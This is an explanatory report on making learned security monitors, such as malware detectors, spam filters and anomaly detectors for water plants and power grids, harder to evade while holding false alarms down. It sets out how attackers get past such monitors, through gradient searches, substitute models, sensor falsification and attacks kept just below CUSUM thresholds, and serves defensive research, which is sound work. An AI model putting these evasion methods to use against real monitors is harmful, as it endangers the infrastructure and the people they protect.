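# Making learned monitors harder to evade under a false-alarm limit

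## Alarm scores, thresholds and evasion

A learned monitor, or detector, is a machine-learning model that scores events and raises an alarm when a score crosses a set threshold. The events might be emails, program files, network connections, sensor readings from a water plant or messages to a language model. Operators use such monitors because they can flag attacks that nobody has written a rule for. But an attacker can study the monitor and rework an attack until its score no longer triggers an alarm. Adversarial machine learning, a field that grew out of work on spam filters in the early 2000s, studies how to build monitors that resist this kind of evasion.

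### Scores and thresholds

Take a monitor whose scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more suspicious events. The threshold, or operating point, is the score at which it raises an alarm. Suppose it scores ten benign events and five attacks (the numbers are invented):

| | Scores | Alarms at threshold 0.8 | Alarms at threshold 0.6 | Alarms at threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten benign events | 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.58, 0.72 | 0 (0%) | 1 (10%) | 5 (50%) |
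| Five attacks | 0.35, 0.55, 0.66, 0.81, 0.93 | 2 (40%) | 3 (60%) | 5 (100%) |

The percentages in the first row are false-alarm rates, the share of benign events that raise an alarm, often called the false-positive rate. Those in the second row are detection rates, the share of attacks that raise an alarm, also known as recall or the true-positive rate. Changing the threshold can change both rates. No threshold catches all five attacks without a false alarm, because one benign event scores 0.72 and one attack scores only 0.35.

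An operator usually chooses a false-alarm limit, the highest false-alarm rate the staff can tolerate, and then sets the threshold as low as that limit allows. In this example, a 10% limit gives a threshold of about 0.6 and a detection rate of 60%. Real limits are often far stricter because benign events vastly outnumber attacks.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The table gives three points on this curve. A common summary is the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign event. Random scoring has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1. This monitor's AUC is 0.86, because the attack has the higher score in 43 of the 50 possible pairs. These measures treat the attacks as fixed, so a good ROC curve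 doesn't guarantee good detection when an attacker modifies them.

### Where the score comes from

A supervised detector learns from labelled examples of both benign events and attacks. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) describes how hard it is to get good examples for malware scanning, a standard use of such detectors. An expert can need around ten hours to characterise one malicious file, so researchers mostly rely on the verdicts of antivirus products, which have blind spots. Benign files are harder to collect than malicious ones. Many researchers used the programs on a fresh Windows installation, and some of the resulting models learned to look for the string "Microsoft Windows" and treat everything else as malware. Malware also keeps changing, because its writers modify their code to avoid detection.

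An anomaly detector learns only from normal data and scores each event by how far it departs from normal. It needs no attack examples, which makes it attractive where attacks are rare or new. One common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained only on normal traffic reconstructs normal traffic well, so its reconstruction error serves as the score, and a high error makes an input suspect.

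In a physical plant, the usual anomaly score is based on the residual, the gap between a measured value and the value the monitor's model predicted. If the model predicts from recent pump activity that a tank's level will be 0.50 metres and the sensor reports 0.53, the residual is 0.03 metres. Sensors are noisy and models are imperfect, so the residual is rarely zero even during normal operation. *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (2019) describes anomaly detection as easy when confidence in the model of normal behaviour is high, and harder as uncertainty grows.

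*Cybersecurity Anomaly Detection in Adversarial Environments* (Bierbrauer, Kritzer and colleagues, 2021) compared several methods, with and without labels, on a dataset of 2.5 million network records, about 321,000 of them malicious. Two methods that used no labels and looked for outlying records reached an AUC of about 0.57 and caught under a quarter of the attacks. A supervised combination of classifiers reached about 0.98. That gap overstates the case against anomaly detection, because the two weak methods learned from a mixture of normal and malicious traffic instead of normal traffic alone. The 0.98 also doesn't measure robustness, because the researchers added manipulated records to some of the training data but tested only on unmodified traffic.

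### Evasion, and what the attacker knows

Evasion means changing an attack at run time so that the trained monitor does not flag it. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself so that the monitor is faulty from the start. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also separates training-stage attacks from deployment-stage attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Poisoning needs its own defences, such as control over where training data comes from. From here on, this report covers only evasion, and assumes that the monitor was trained on uncorrupted data and that the attacker can change only what the monitor scores.

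The extreme case is a stealthy attack, which is designed so that the score never crosses the threshold. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) describes attackers who stay close to the plant's expected behaviour and inject just enough false data at each step to reach their goal.

What such an attacker can do depends partly on what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the monitor, including its training data and learned parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how it works, but may be able to submit inputs and see the verdicts. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of which features the monitor uses but not the weights it puts on them. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) doubt that a black-box attacker is ever as ignorant as the name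 suggests. Anyone trying to get past a malware scanner, for example, knows that it scans for malware and must have some idea which changes to a file could affect the result.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. The term exists because so many defences looked good until someone attacked them this way. NIST reports that one team designed adaptive attacks against 13 published defences and got past all of them.

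Real attackers seldom work as hard as a white-box test assumes. NIST also describes a study in which researchers reviewed 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it, by methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no optimisation. A white-box test will therefore often overstate how much evasion to expect on an ordinary day, but it provides a bound that a test against crude attacks can't. If the monitor withstands an attacker who knows everything about it and is limited to a stated set of changes, weaker attackers limited to the same set should do no better.

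### The worst case as a formula

The defender's problem then becomes a game with two moves. The defender picks a detector, the attacker sees it and replies with the most damaging change allowed, and the defender wants the detector that comes off best after that reply. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the version that most later work uses, and they trace its form back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

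$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an event, $y$ is its true label (benign or attack), and $\theta$ denotes the detector's parameters. The loss $L$ is large when the detector misclassifies the event. The attacker picks the change $\delta$ from the set $S$ of allowed changes (the perturbation set). The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over events.

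The inner maximum covers every change in the allowed set $S$, including ones nobody has thought of. If it is small for a given event, none of these changes fools the detector on that event. However, the inner maximum is hard to compute exactly for a large neural network, so in practice a search procedure approximates it, and a weak search makes the detector look safer than it is.

Two adjustments make the formula fit a monitor better. First, the maximum can apply to the attack examples alone. As written, the formula lets the adversary tamper with every event, but the people behind benign events are normally not trying to look like attackers. Second, an operator with a hard false-alarm limit has to add it as a separate constraint. A monitor that raised an alarm on every event would defeat every evasion attempt. The average discourages this by counting mistakes on benign events, but it does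 not guarantee that the monitor stays within the limit.

### From spam filters to adversarial examples

Training against an attacker's best reply predates the current interest in neural networks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) applied the idea to spam. It starts with an ordinary filter that weights each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail. The sum of the weights is the score, and the relative penalties for the two kinds of mistake set the threshold. In a test on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, with no spammer interfering, raising the penalty for a false alarm from 10 to 1,000 increased missed spam from 94 messages to 165 and reduced false alarms from two to one.

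Then they simulated a spammer who knew the filter and could add up to 20 words to each message. The filter missed all 481 spam messages. They then built a second filter that accounts for the probability that an innocent-looking message is disguised spam. At the lowest penalty, it missed 93 and raised no false alarms, slightly better than the original filter had done on unaltered mail.

That looks too good, and the order of moves explains much of it. The simulated spammer adapted to the old filter, and the new filter was built to counter that spammer, so the defender moved last, whereas the attacker moves last in the min-max formula. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep taking turns, with the spammer working from an approximation of each new filter, the game never settled. The filter stopped treating the words the spammer had overused as innocent, the spammer dropped them, and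 the filter came to treat them as innocent again. The filter's average payoff swung back and forth between two values.

For some years afterwards, researchers hoped that nonlinear models, whose scores are not just a weighted sum of their inputs, would be harder to evade. Two researchers reported in 2013 that their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past such a detector. As Biggio and Roli point out, the strategy was suited to linear detectors, so its failure was weak evidence that nonlinear ones are harder to evade.

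Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked the nonlinear models directly in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. They used the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest, to make a malicious PDF's score as low as possible within a fixed number of additions to the file. A low score matters because a defender can catch an attack just under the threshold by lowering the threshold slightly. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a linear detector missed almost every attack after five to ten additions. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, but mainly because their scores were so flat over large regions that the search had no slope to follow. When the researchers also steered the search towards known benign files, the networks missed far more attacks.

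Keeping the detector secret helped very little in the same experiments. An attacker who trained a substitute on 100 files labeled by the real detector evaded the real one only slightly less often than an attacker with full access to it.

At about the same time, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) came across the weakness while studying how image classifiers work. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they reported that changes too small for a person to notice could change a network's answer, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. Networks still classified about half of the handwritten digits correctly when random noise made them hardly readable, but none after adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large, so tests with random noise reveal little about the worst case. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained on different data, which is part of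 why substitute models are so useful to an attacker.

Linear classifiers are also vulnerable to small adversarial changes, as the spam work had already shown and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) noted, although people often took this for a flaw peculiar to deep networks. The problem has not gone away. A recent theoretical paper is titled *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026); convolutional networks are a standard design for images. For monitors, the emphasis on tiny changes can mislead, because a malicious PDF has to keep working but doesn't have to look the same as before. Biggio and Roli argue that a security test should let the attacker change the input as much as a set limit allows, and should report how detection falls as that limit rises.

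### Less room for the attacker, more false alarms

The attack that scores 0.93 in the invented table shows how the threshold affects evasion. With the threshold at 0.8, the attacker has to lower the score by a little over 0.13 to escape. With the threshold at 0.3, the score has to fall by more than 0.63, which probably takes many more changes and may be impossible without breaking the attack. For resisting evasion alone, the lower threshold is clearly better.

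Biggio and colleagues expected this sort of gain to involve a trade-off, writing that "improving security probably must be balanced with a higher FP [false positive] rate". The same conflict arises in industrial control. The poster *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems* aims to set thresholds that prevent undetected safety violations while keeping false alarms to a minimum. These two aims require moving the threshold in opposite directions. At a threshold of 0.3, the attacker has the least room of any setting in the table, but half of all benign events raise an alarm.

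## Which manipulations the attacker is allowed

How far an attacker can lower a score depends on the changes they can make as well as on the threshold. The min-max formula contains a set $S$ of allowed changes, but somebody has to decide what goes into it. For a monitor with score $f$ and threshold $\tau$, robustness on an attack $x$ means

$$f(x+\delta) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every } \delta \in S(x)$$

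Without a definition of $S(x)$ this has no content, and two papers that both report a "robust" detector may have tested quite different things.

### Four kinds of perturbation set

A detector usually works on features, numbers that describe an event, such as a file's size or the number of bytes a computer has sent. The most common perturbation set, the norm ball, comes from research on images. It limits the norm of the change $\delta$, a measure of the change's overall size. The condition $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$ lets each feature change by at most $\epsilon$ in either direction, while $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon$ limits the straight-line distance between the old features and the new ones. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) applies the first condition to malware, after putting all the features on a common scale.

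A sparse set limits how many features the attacker can change, but not how much each one can change. The condition is $\lVert\delta\rVert_0 \le k$, where $\lVert\delta\rVert_0$ is the number of changed features. It suits an attacker who controls $k$ sensors and can make them report any value.

In a one-directional set, the attacker can raise features but not lower them, so $\delta_j \ge 0$ for every feature $j$. Researchers use this set for malware because an attacker can easily add things to a program but may break it by taking things out. They often combine this condition with others. For example, the attacker in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) can raise either 200 or 1,000 of 16,978 features, can't lower any, and must keep every value between 0 and 1.

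A transformation-based set starts from edits to the real object. Let $z$ be a program, $\varphi(z)$ its features, $\mathcal{T}$ the sequences of edits available to the attacker, and $\mathrm{Sem}(z)$ what the program does. Then

$$S(z) = \{\varphi(T(z)) - \varphi(z) \;:\; T \in \mathcal{T},\ \mathrm{Sem}(T(z)) = \mathrm{Sem}(z)\}$$

*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) restricts attacks on Windows programs in much this way.

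Whether a detector is judged robust can depend on which manipulations the attacker is allowed. Suppose a detector has three features, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each between 0 and 1, and computes the score $f = 0.4 + 0.4a + 0.2b - 0.4c$. It raises an alarm when $f$ reaches 0.6. An attack with $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.7$ and $c = 0.3$ scores 0.78.

| Allowed changes | Condition | Lowest score the attacker can reach | Alarm? |
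|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature, by at most 0.1 | $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 0.1$ | 0.68 | Yes |
| Any one feature, by any amount | $\lVert\delta\rVert_0 \le 1$ | 0.42 | No |
| Increases only | $\delta_j \ge 0$ | 0.50 | No |
| The only edit that keeps the program working | $\delta = (0.1, 0.3, 0.4)$ | 0.72 | Yes |

This detector is robust to changes of up to 0.1, but that doesn't protect it if the attacker can raise $c$ to 1. Because $c$ has a negative weight, an attacker can lower the score by adding something harmless. Monotone classifiers prevent this by design, since their scores never fall when a feature rises.

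### Feature vectors and real files

The norm, sparse and one-directional conditions all describe changes to a list of numbers, the feature vector. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues distinguish this feature space from the problem space of real files, messages and recordings in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019). To evade a malware detector, an attacker needs a program that runs, but feature extraction discards so much information that the attacker generally can't work back from a chosen vector to a program. *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on such detectors, calls this the inverse mapping problem.

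An edit can also change features the attacker didn't target. Adding a function call to an Android app means adding its parameters and the code it depends on, which changes other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. In the last row of the table, the code that raises $c$ also raises $a$ and $b$, so the score falls only to 0.72, although it could fall to 0.50 under the increases-only set.

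Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results relating feature-space changes to real edits. If the feature-space set covers everything real edits can do to the features, and no change in the set evades the detector, then no real edit evades it either. The converse needs the much stronger condition that the attacker has a real edit for every change in the set. Programs don't meet this condition, but images come close because an attacker can change each pixel independently.

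Their scheme asks for four decisions about what counts as a real edit:

- which edits the attacker has available;
- which behaviour has to survive, as judged by a set of tests, since no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing;
- whether the result must look plausible to a human analyst;
- which routine clean-up steps, such as the removal of dead code, the manipulation must withstand.

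*DroidBreaker* (2026) keeps the requirements that the edit be feasible and preserve behaviour, but argues against strictly requiring that it survive clean-up and look plausible. Its reasons are that no machine-learning malware detector yet performs that clean-up, and that earlier work never validated its notion of plausibility empirically. This is the cautious position for a defender, since dropping a requirement enlarges the set of manipulations the attacker is allowed.

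An easier validity check tests whether a manipulated vector obeys the arithmetic that holds for every real event. In network traffic, for example, total bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) ran such checks on the output of a standard gradient attack, which limits only the size of the change. No vectors passed for either botnet traffic or Windows malware. An attack that took the written constraints into account passed every time on malware, but passing doesn't guarantee that a working program with those features exists.

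### Malware can move a long way

So a norm ball contains many vectors that no attacker could produce. That alone wouldn't make it an unsafe choice, but for malware it often also excludes vectors that attackers do produce.

The small-change assumption suits attacks that a person will look at. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives the example of a spam message with a bank's logo, which the spammer can alter to confuse a filter but which the recipient still has to recognise. Malware only has to keep working. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) notes that even a small change can break it. Removing a single JavaScript tag may disable the malware, whereas inserting many instructions that do nothing is a large change by any norm and leaves it intact.

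Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how far two attacks moved malware samples, dividing each distance by the distance from the original sample to the nearest correctly classified benign file. The average ratio was 0.02 for the gradient attack. It was 42.26, roughly 2,000 times as large, for a tool that edits real Windows programs and runs them to check that they still work. The two attacks also moved the samples in different directions.

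Retraining the detector on unrealistic manipulations barely helped. The original detector caught 76.3% of the programs that had actually been edited. Retraining on the gradient attack's vectors raised this to 76.8%, and using four times as many vectors didn't help. Retraining on the editing tool's output raised it to 95.2%. The unrealistic vectors are much faster to produce, at about 0.002 seconds each, compared with 45 seconds for an edited program.

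Training on unrealistic vectors also worked for botnet traffic. On one dataset, an attack that respected the traffic constraints always evaded the original detector but never evaded one trained on unrealistic vectors. The constrained attack and the attack that produced the unrealistic vectors changed the inputs in nearly the same direction there, and both altered the same feature most. But the constrained attack also had to stay within a norm limit, so this result is weaker evidence about attackers who have no such limit.

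Counting changed features can also be misleading. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked an Android malware detector and a hardened version that spreads its weight over more features, so that an attacker has to change more of them. The hardened version is clearly better by that count. But an attacker can add many features at once by inserting code from benign apps. With such insertions, Pierazzi and colleagues produced an evading variant of every detected app on which their tool ran without error, for both detectors. Most of the insertions took under 100 seconds.

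Results on malicious PDFs were more encouraging. Tong and colleagues tested detectors with a tool that edits real files and confirms that they remain malicious. One detector, which looks at a file's structure, withstood the tool on 16% of 100 test files. Training it on feature changes, with a penalty on the size of the changes, raised this to 62%, and training it on the tool's output raised it to 96%. For a detector that looks at a file's content, training on feature changes alone raised the figure from 2% to 100%. The structural detectors improved when the researchers froze what they call conserved features, which an attacker can't change on their own without breaking the malicious function. Freezing these features keeps the allowed changes closer to those possible in a real file, without requiring anyone to edit thousands of files.

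One-directional sets don't limit the size of a change, which suits malware better, but some features don't belong in them. Gimenez and colleagues point out that adding text to a program can't reduce the total amount of text but can reduce the share of any particular character, so features that record proportions can go down. An attacker may also be able to replace one system call with an equivalent, which lowers one count and raises another. The possible changes also depend on whether the attacker has the source code. Someone who has bought finished malware will struggle to remove the functions it imports, while someone with the source code may not.

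### Which sensors, and what a plant can do

For industrial monitors, the allowed manipulations depend first on which part of the system the attacker has compromised. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) studies attackers who tamper with a water system and falsify the readings that reach its detector. An attacker inside the central control system can alter every reading, but one who has compromised a single substation can alter only readings from the sensors connected to it. The falsified readings must also make physical sense. For example, a pump must be either on or off, and a stopped pump must have a speed reading of zero.

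These limits hampered a crude attack far more than a careful one, so a small $k$ is not much reassurance by itself. On a simulated network with 43 variables, replaying old normal readings for every variable cut the detection rate from 60% to zero. But when the attacker controlled fewer than about 40 variables, replay raised more alarms than no concealment, because the old values no longer matched the live ones. On data from a real test plant with 82 sensors, an attacker who knew the detector cut its detection rate from 68% to 12% by altering only four readings.

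Those attackers falsified only the reports, so the physical damage continued. If the manipulated features include the state of the equipment, evading the monitor can undo the attack. *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* (Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attacker who shuts valves to cut off an area's water. A search for a low anomaly score might reopen the valves, which would end the attack.

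Their evaluation method screens out such cases with support models, additional classifiers that vote on whether a manipulated sample is still anomalous. They tried it on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements and 11 control variables. It works as follows:

1. Train the detectors under test, here two neural networks, one recurrent and one convolutional. On the same data, train support models of a very different design, here two ensembles of decision trees, to separate normal from abnormal.
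2. Manipulate anomalous samples in small steps, and stop as soon as the detector labels a sample normal.
3. Discard the sample if a majority of the support models also label it normal. With two support models, both had to agree.
4. For each remaining sample, compute the relative change $\lVert x' - x\rVert / \lVert x\rVert$, where $x'$ is the manipulated version of $x$. A larger value counts as more robust.

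The vote discarded about 15% of the samples that evaded the convolutional network and 10% of those that evaded the recurrent one. After this screening, the median relative change was 1.11 for the convolutional network and 0.60 for the recurrent one. Without it, both networks looked about twice as robust.

The screening is useful, but the vote is a rough check. Perales Gómez and colleagues acknowledge that other support models could give other results, and the support models they used were less accurate than the detectors being checked. If a manipulation fools the support models too, the method discards a dangerous sample as harmless. The vote also doesn't test whether the plant could ever produce the sample, which is open to question when the typical change is larger than the sample itself. Which detector seems harder to evade also depends on the measure, since the convolutional network required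 larger changes but the attack produced more evading samples against it (2.5 million compared with 2.4 million after screening).

### Too small or too large

A set that is too small leaves out changes the attacker can make, as the norm-bounded training on Windows malware did. A list of real edits can also be too small. Tong and colleagues found that PDF detectors trained against one editing tool were fragile against other attacks. Detectors trained on feature-space changes, with the conserved features held fixed, withstood all of those attacks, so breadth in the training attack was more useful here than realism.

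Making the set $S(x)$ too large causes false alarms. Suppose that $S(x)$ includes a change that gives the attack $x$ exactly the features of a benign event $b$. Robustness on $x$ then requires $f(b) \ge \tau$, so the monitor has to raise an alarm on $b$. In the valve example, a set large enough to include reopening the valves also includes normal operation, so a detector robust over the whole set would have to flag a plant with nothing wrong.

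When Tong and colleagues cut the penalty on large feature changes by a factor of ten, the structural PDF detector became slightly more robust but noticeably worse on unmodified files. A newer version of that detector, trained with the lower penalty, kept an AUC above 0.99, but its detection rate fell significantly at false-alarm rates below 1%, where an operator with a strict limit has to work.

A single set of allowed manipulations can be both too broad and too narrow. A norm ball around malware features may include vectors that no program has and leave out programs that attackers can easily make. The defender then accepts extra false alarms to protect against attacks that can't happen.

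Even when the set is exactly right, it may contain no successful attack. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, writes $\mathcal{V}(m)$ for all the variants of a malware sample $m$ that still work, and $D(m') = 0$ when the detector $D$ passes a variant $m'$ as benign. The feasible evasion set is

$$\mathcal{E}(m, D) = \{m' \in \mathcal{V}(m) \;:\; D(m') = 0\}$$

Since every variant has to preserve the malicious function, the detector may flag all of them. Then $\mathcal{E}(m, D)$ is empty and no attack on that sample can succeed. Rullo presents this as an obstacle for people who want to generate evading malware as training data, but for a defender an empty set is the goal. The argument shows only that empty sets are possible, and the Android results suggest that they are rare for ordinary detectors. Rullo also shows that when evading variants exist, no fixed number of search steps is sure to find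 one. An attack may therefore fail because the set is empty or because the search stopped too soon.

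## How much damage an attacker can do without raising an alarm

In a physical plant, some attack can almost always evade the monitor. The attacker can usually shrink a false sensor reading until the residual falls below the threshold, and a small false reading may still do harm if it lasts long enough. A defender therefore needs to know how much harm an attack can do while staying below the threshold, and how that amount changes when the threshold moves.

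### Why the detection rate stops being useful

Urbina and colleagues used a water-treatment testbed, a room-sized plant that purifies real water in six stages. In one stage, a pump adds acid to keep the pH near 7. A pH below 5 would damage the filtration membranes and pipes downstream. Their monitor predicted the pH from the commands sent to the pump and raised an alarm when the residual, the gap between predicted and measured pH, was too large. They tried a stateless test, which uses only the current residual, and a stateful test, which adds up residuals over time. They set both thresholds to give a 1% chance of a false alarm.

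When the researchers faked a high pH reading so that the pump kept running, both tests raised an alarm. When they made the pump ignore stop commands but report that it had stopped, only the stateful test raised an alarm. The stateful test also detected several random attacks, so an ROC curve drawn from these experiments would have shown a detection rate of 100%.

None of those attacks were designed to avoid detection. A stealthy attacker who knows the threshold designs a new attack for each setting, so the detection rate is zero by definition. The ROC curve is then flat at zero for every monitor, so it can't distinguish good monitors from bad ones, and neither can any other measure that relies on a detection rate.

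The threshold still matters, because it limits how far the attacker can depart from the plant's expected behaviour. Urbina and colleagues therefore replace the detection rate with the damage that undetected attacks can do. They plot two quantities for each threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{impact}(\tau) = \max_{\text{score}\,\le\,\tau} \frac{\Delta X}{T}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T_{\text{fa}}] \approx \frac{T_E}{n_{\text{FA}}}$$

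The first is the largest deviation $\Delta X$ that an undetected attack can force on some important variable, such as the pH, divided by the attack's duration $T$. The second is the expected time between false alarms. The defender estimates it by running the plant without attacks for a time $T_E$ and counting the false alarms $n_{\text{FA}}$. One monitor is better than another if it allows less damage for the same time between false alarms.

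They prefer to measure the time between false alarms because a false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the monitor makes a decision. At one decision per second, a rate of 0.1% means a false alarm about every 17 minutes. A stateful test can also put off a decision until it has more readings, so the number of decisions isn't fixed. And a low rate can look reassuring even when attacks are so rare that most alarms are false.

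### The worst case for two tests

The stateless test raises an alarm when the size of the residual, $|r_k|$, exceeds $\tau$ at step $k$. It ignores residuals from earlier steps, so the worst undetected attack biases the reading by the full $\tau$ at every step. Over $N$ steps the biases add up to $N\tau$.

The stateful test that Urbina and colleagues use most is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It keeps a running total $S$, which starts at zero:

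$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - \delta)$$

An alarm sounds when $S$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$, and $S$ then resets to zero. The defender sets the drift allowance $\delta$ slightly above the average size of the residual in normal operation, so that ordinary noise doesn't push $S$ steadily upwards.

An attacker who starts when $S = 0$ can make one jump of $\tau + \delta$, which brings the total exactly to the threshold. From then on, any residual larger than $\delta$ would raise an alarm, so the attacker can add only $\delta$ per step. Splitting up the jump doesn't help. The total after $N$ steps is at least the sum of all the terms $|r_k| - \delta$, so keeping it at or below $\tau$ requires

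$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} |r_k| \le \tau + N\delta$$

Suppose a monitor predicts a tank's next level from the last reported level and the known flows in and out. If an attacker reports a level 6 mm lower than predicted, the next prediction also starts 6 mm lower, so the gap between the true and reported levels is the sum of the biases in each report. The table compares a stateless threshold of 6 mm with a CUSUM threshold of 10 mm and an allowance of 2 mm. The numbers are invented, and we assume that both tests raise false alarms equally often.

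| Steps under attack | Largest gap, stateless test | Largest gap, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 mm | 12 mm |
| 10 | 60 mm | 30 mm |
| 50 | 300 mm | 110 mm |
| 100 | 600 mm | 210 mm |

CUSUM allows a larger gap than the stateless test for the first two steps and a much smaller one after that, but the gap still grows. If the tank overflows once the true level is 300 mm above the reported one, the attacker needs 50 steps against the stateless test and 145 against CUSUM. The extra steps give operators more time to notice the problem in another way, such as by looking at the tank.

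In a long attack, the allowance $\delta$ matters far more than the CUSUM threshold. The defender can't set $\delta$ to zero, because ordinary residuals would then accumulate until their total crossed the threshold. A better model of the plant allows a smaller $\delta$, because more accurate predictions leave smaller residuals.

These worst-case attacks are greedy: the attacker takes as much as possible at each step. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016), a longer account of the work, also reports attacks that spread the deviation differently, none of which did more damage. It notes that the best strategy depends on the process. When biases simply add up, as in the tank example, the inequality above proves that no other strategy can produce a larger final gap.

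### A testbed, a water utility and a simulated grid

To compare monitors in this way, a researcher needs realistic false alarms and realistic attacks, and no single setting provides both. Urbina and colleagues used three settings and rated how well each could measure the two quantities:

| Setting | Time between false alarms | Damage from undetected attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic from a working utility | Well suited | Least suited |
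| Physical testbed | Partly suited | Partly suited |
| Simulation | Least suited | Well suited |

Recorded traffic contains the noise and odd events of a real plant, but it can't respond to an attack. A testbed can, although it is smaller than a real plant, and some attacks would break the equipment or endanger people. A simulation can model a full-size plant and run those attacks safely, but its noise is only as realistic as its equations.

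The first testbed experiment returned to the pH stage, this time with an attacker who knew the monitor and stayed below its threshold. It compared a linear model of the process with two nonlinear ones, using ten undetected attacks that lasted four minutes on average. An attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH below 5 against the most detailed nonlinear model, but less than three against either of the others. None of the models prevented this indefinitely. The comparison covered only false alarms up to about two minutes apart, a rate few operators would accept.

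The tank results were more encouraging. The controller stopped filling the tank when the reported level reached 0.8 metres, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 metres, so an attacker had to make the reported level 0.3 metres lower than the real one. The model came directly from the physics of water flowing in and out, so its predictions were very accurate. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes. With the stateless test, only very low thresholds prevented an overflow, and they caused many false alarms. With CUSUM, a threshold with an expected 170 minutes between false alarms prevented any overflow. That interval is a rough estimate, because the eight-hour attack-free run would contain only about three false alarms at that threshold.

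The second setting was a large water utility in the United States, where the researchers recorded more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic. The network had over 100 programmable controllers, the small industrial computers that operate pumps and valves. Only 3.2% of the recorded signals varied continuously, and the researchers used autoregressive models to predict each of these from its own past values. They inserted ten-minute attacks into the recordings. CUSUM again allowed smaller deviations than the stateless test when both had the same time between false alarms. Raising CUSUM's threshold made little difference to the damage, as the formula predicts for long attacks.

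The recordings also contained 4,310 pairs of signals with a statistically significant correlation. Using one signal to help predict a closely correlated one further reduced the largest undetected deviation. This works only if the attacker has compromised just one of the two signals.

The third setting was a simulated power grid whose controllers try to keep the frequency at 60 Hz. A sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can damage generators. Urbina and colleagues compared autoregressive models with input-output models, which also use the controller's commands. The input-output models reduced the largest deviation from false sensor readings by about a factor of ten, because the false readings had to be consistent with the commands as well as with earlier readings. They found that an input-output model with CUSUM was the only combination that kept the frequency within the safe 0.5 Hz. The stateless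 test performed better only at thresholds so low that false alarms occurred about every 2.4 seconds.

The damage in the simulation depended on the controller as well as the monitor. In these runs, the attacker altered the power sent to the grid but couldn't falsify the frequency readings. With proportional control, which responds only to the current error, the attacker could keep the frequency wrong for as long as the attack lasted. Adding integral control, which also responds to the accumulated error, brought the frequency back to 60 Hz, but only after a larger temporary deviation. A defender who measured only the final deviation would have missed the most dangerous moment. The simulated attacker knew in advance how much electricity consumers would use, so a real attacker would probably do less damage or risk raising an alarm.

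CUSUM's advantage is credible because it appeared in all three settings, including the one with real operational noise. The sizes of the improvements are less certain because the damage to the utility was calculated on recordings, although its false alarms were real, and both figures for the grid came from a simulation.

### Thresholds that hold for any noise

All of this assumes that the defender knows how often each threshold will cause false alarms. Engineers often calculate this rate by assuming that the noise is Gaussian. If large errors are more common than under a Gaussian distribution, false alarms will exceed the limit. *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2019) derives a threshold without assuming any particular shape for the noise distribution.

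Their score applies to a monitor with several sensors. The residual $r$ is then a list of $p$ numbers, and $\Sigma$ is its covariance, which describes how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared normalised residual:

$$z = r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r$$

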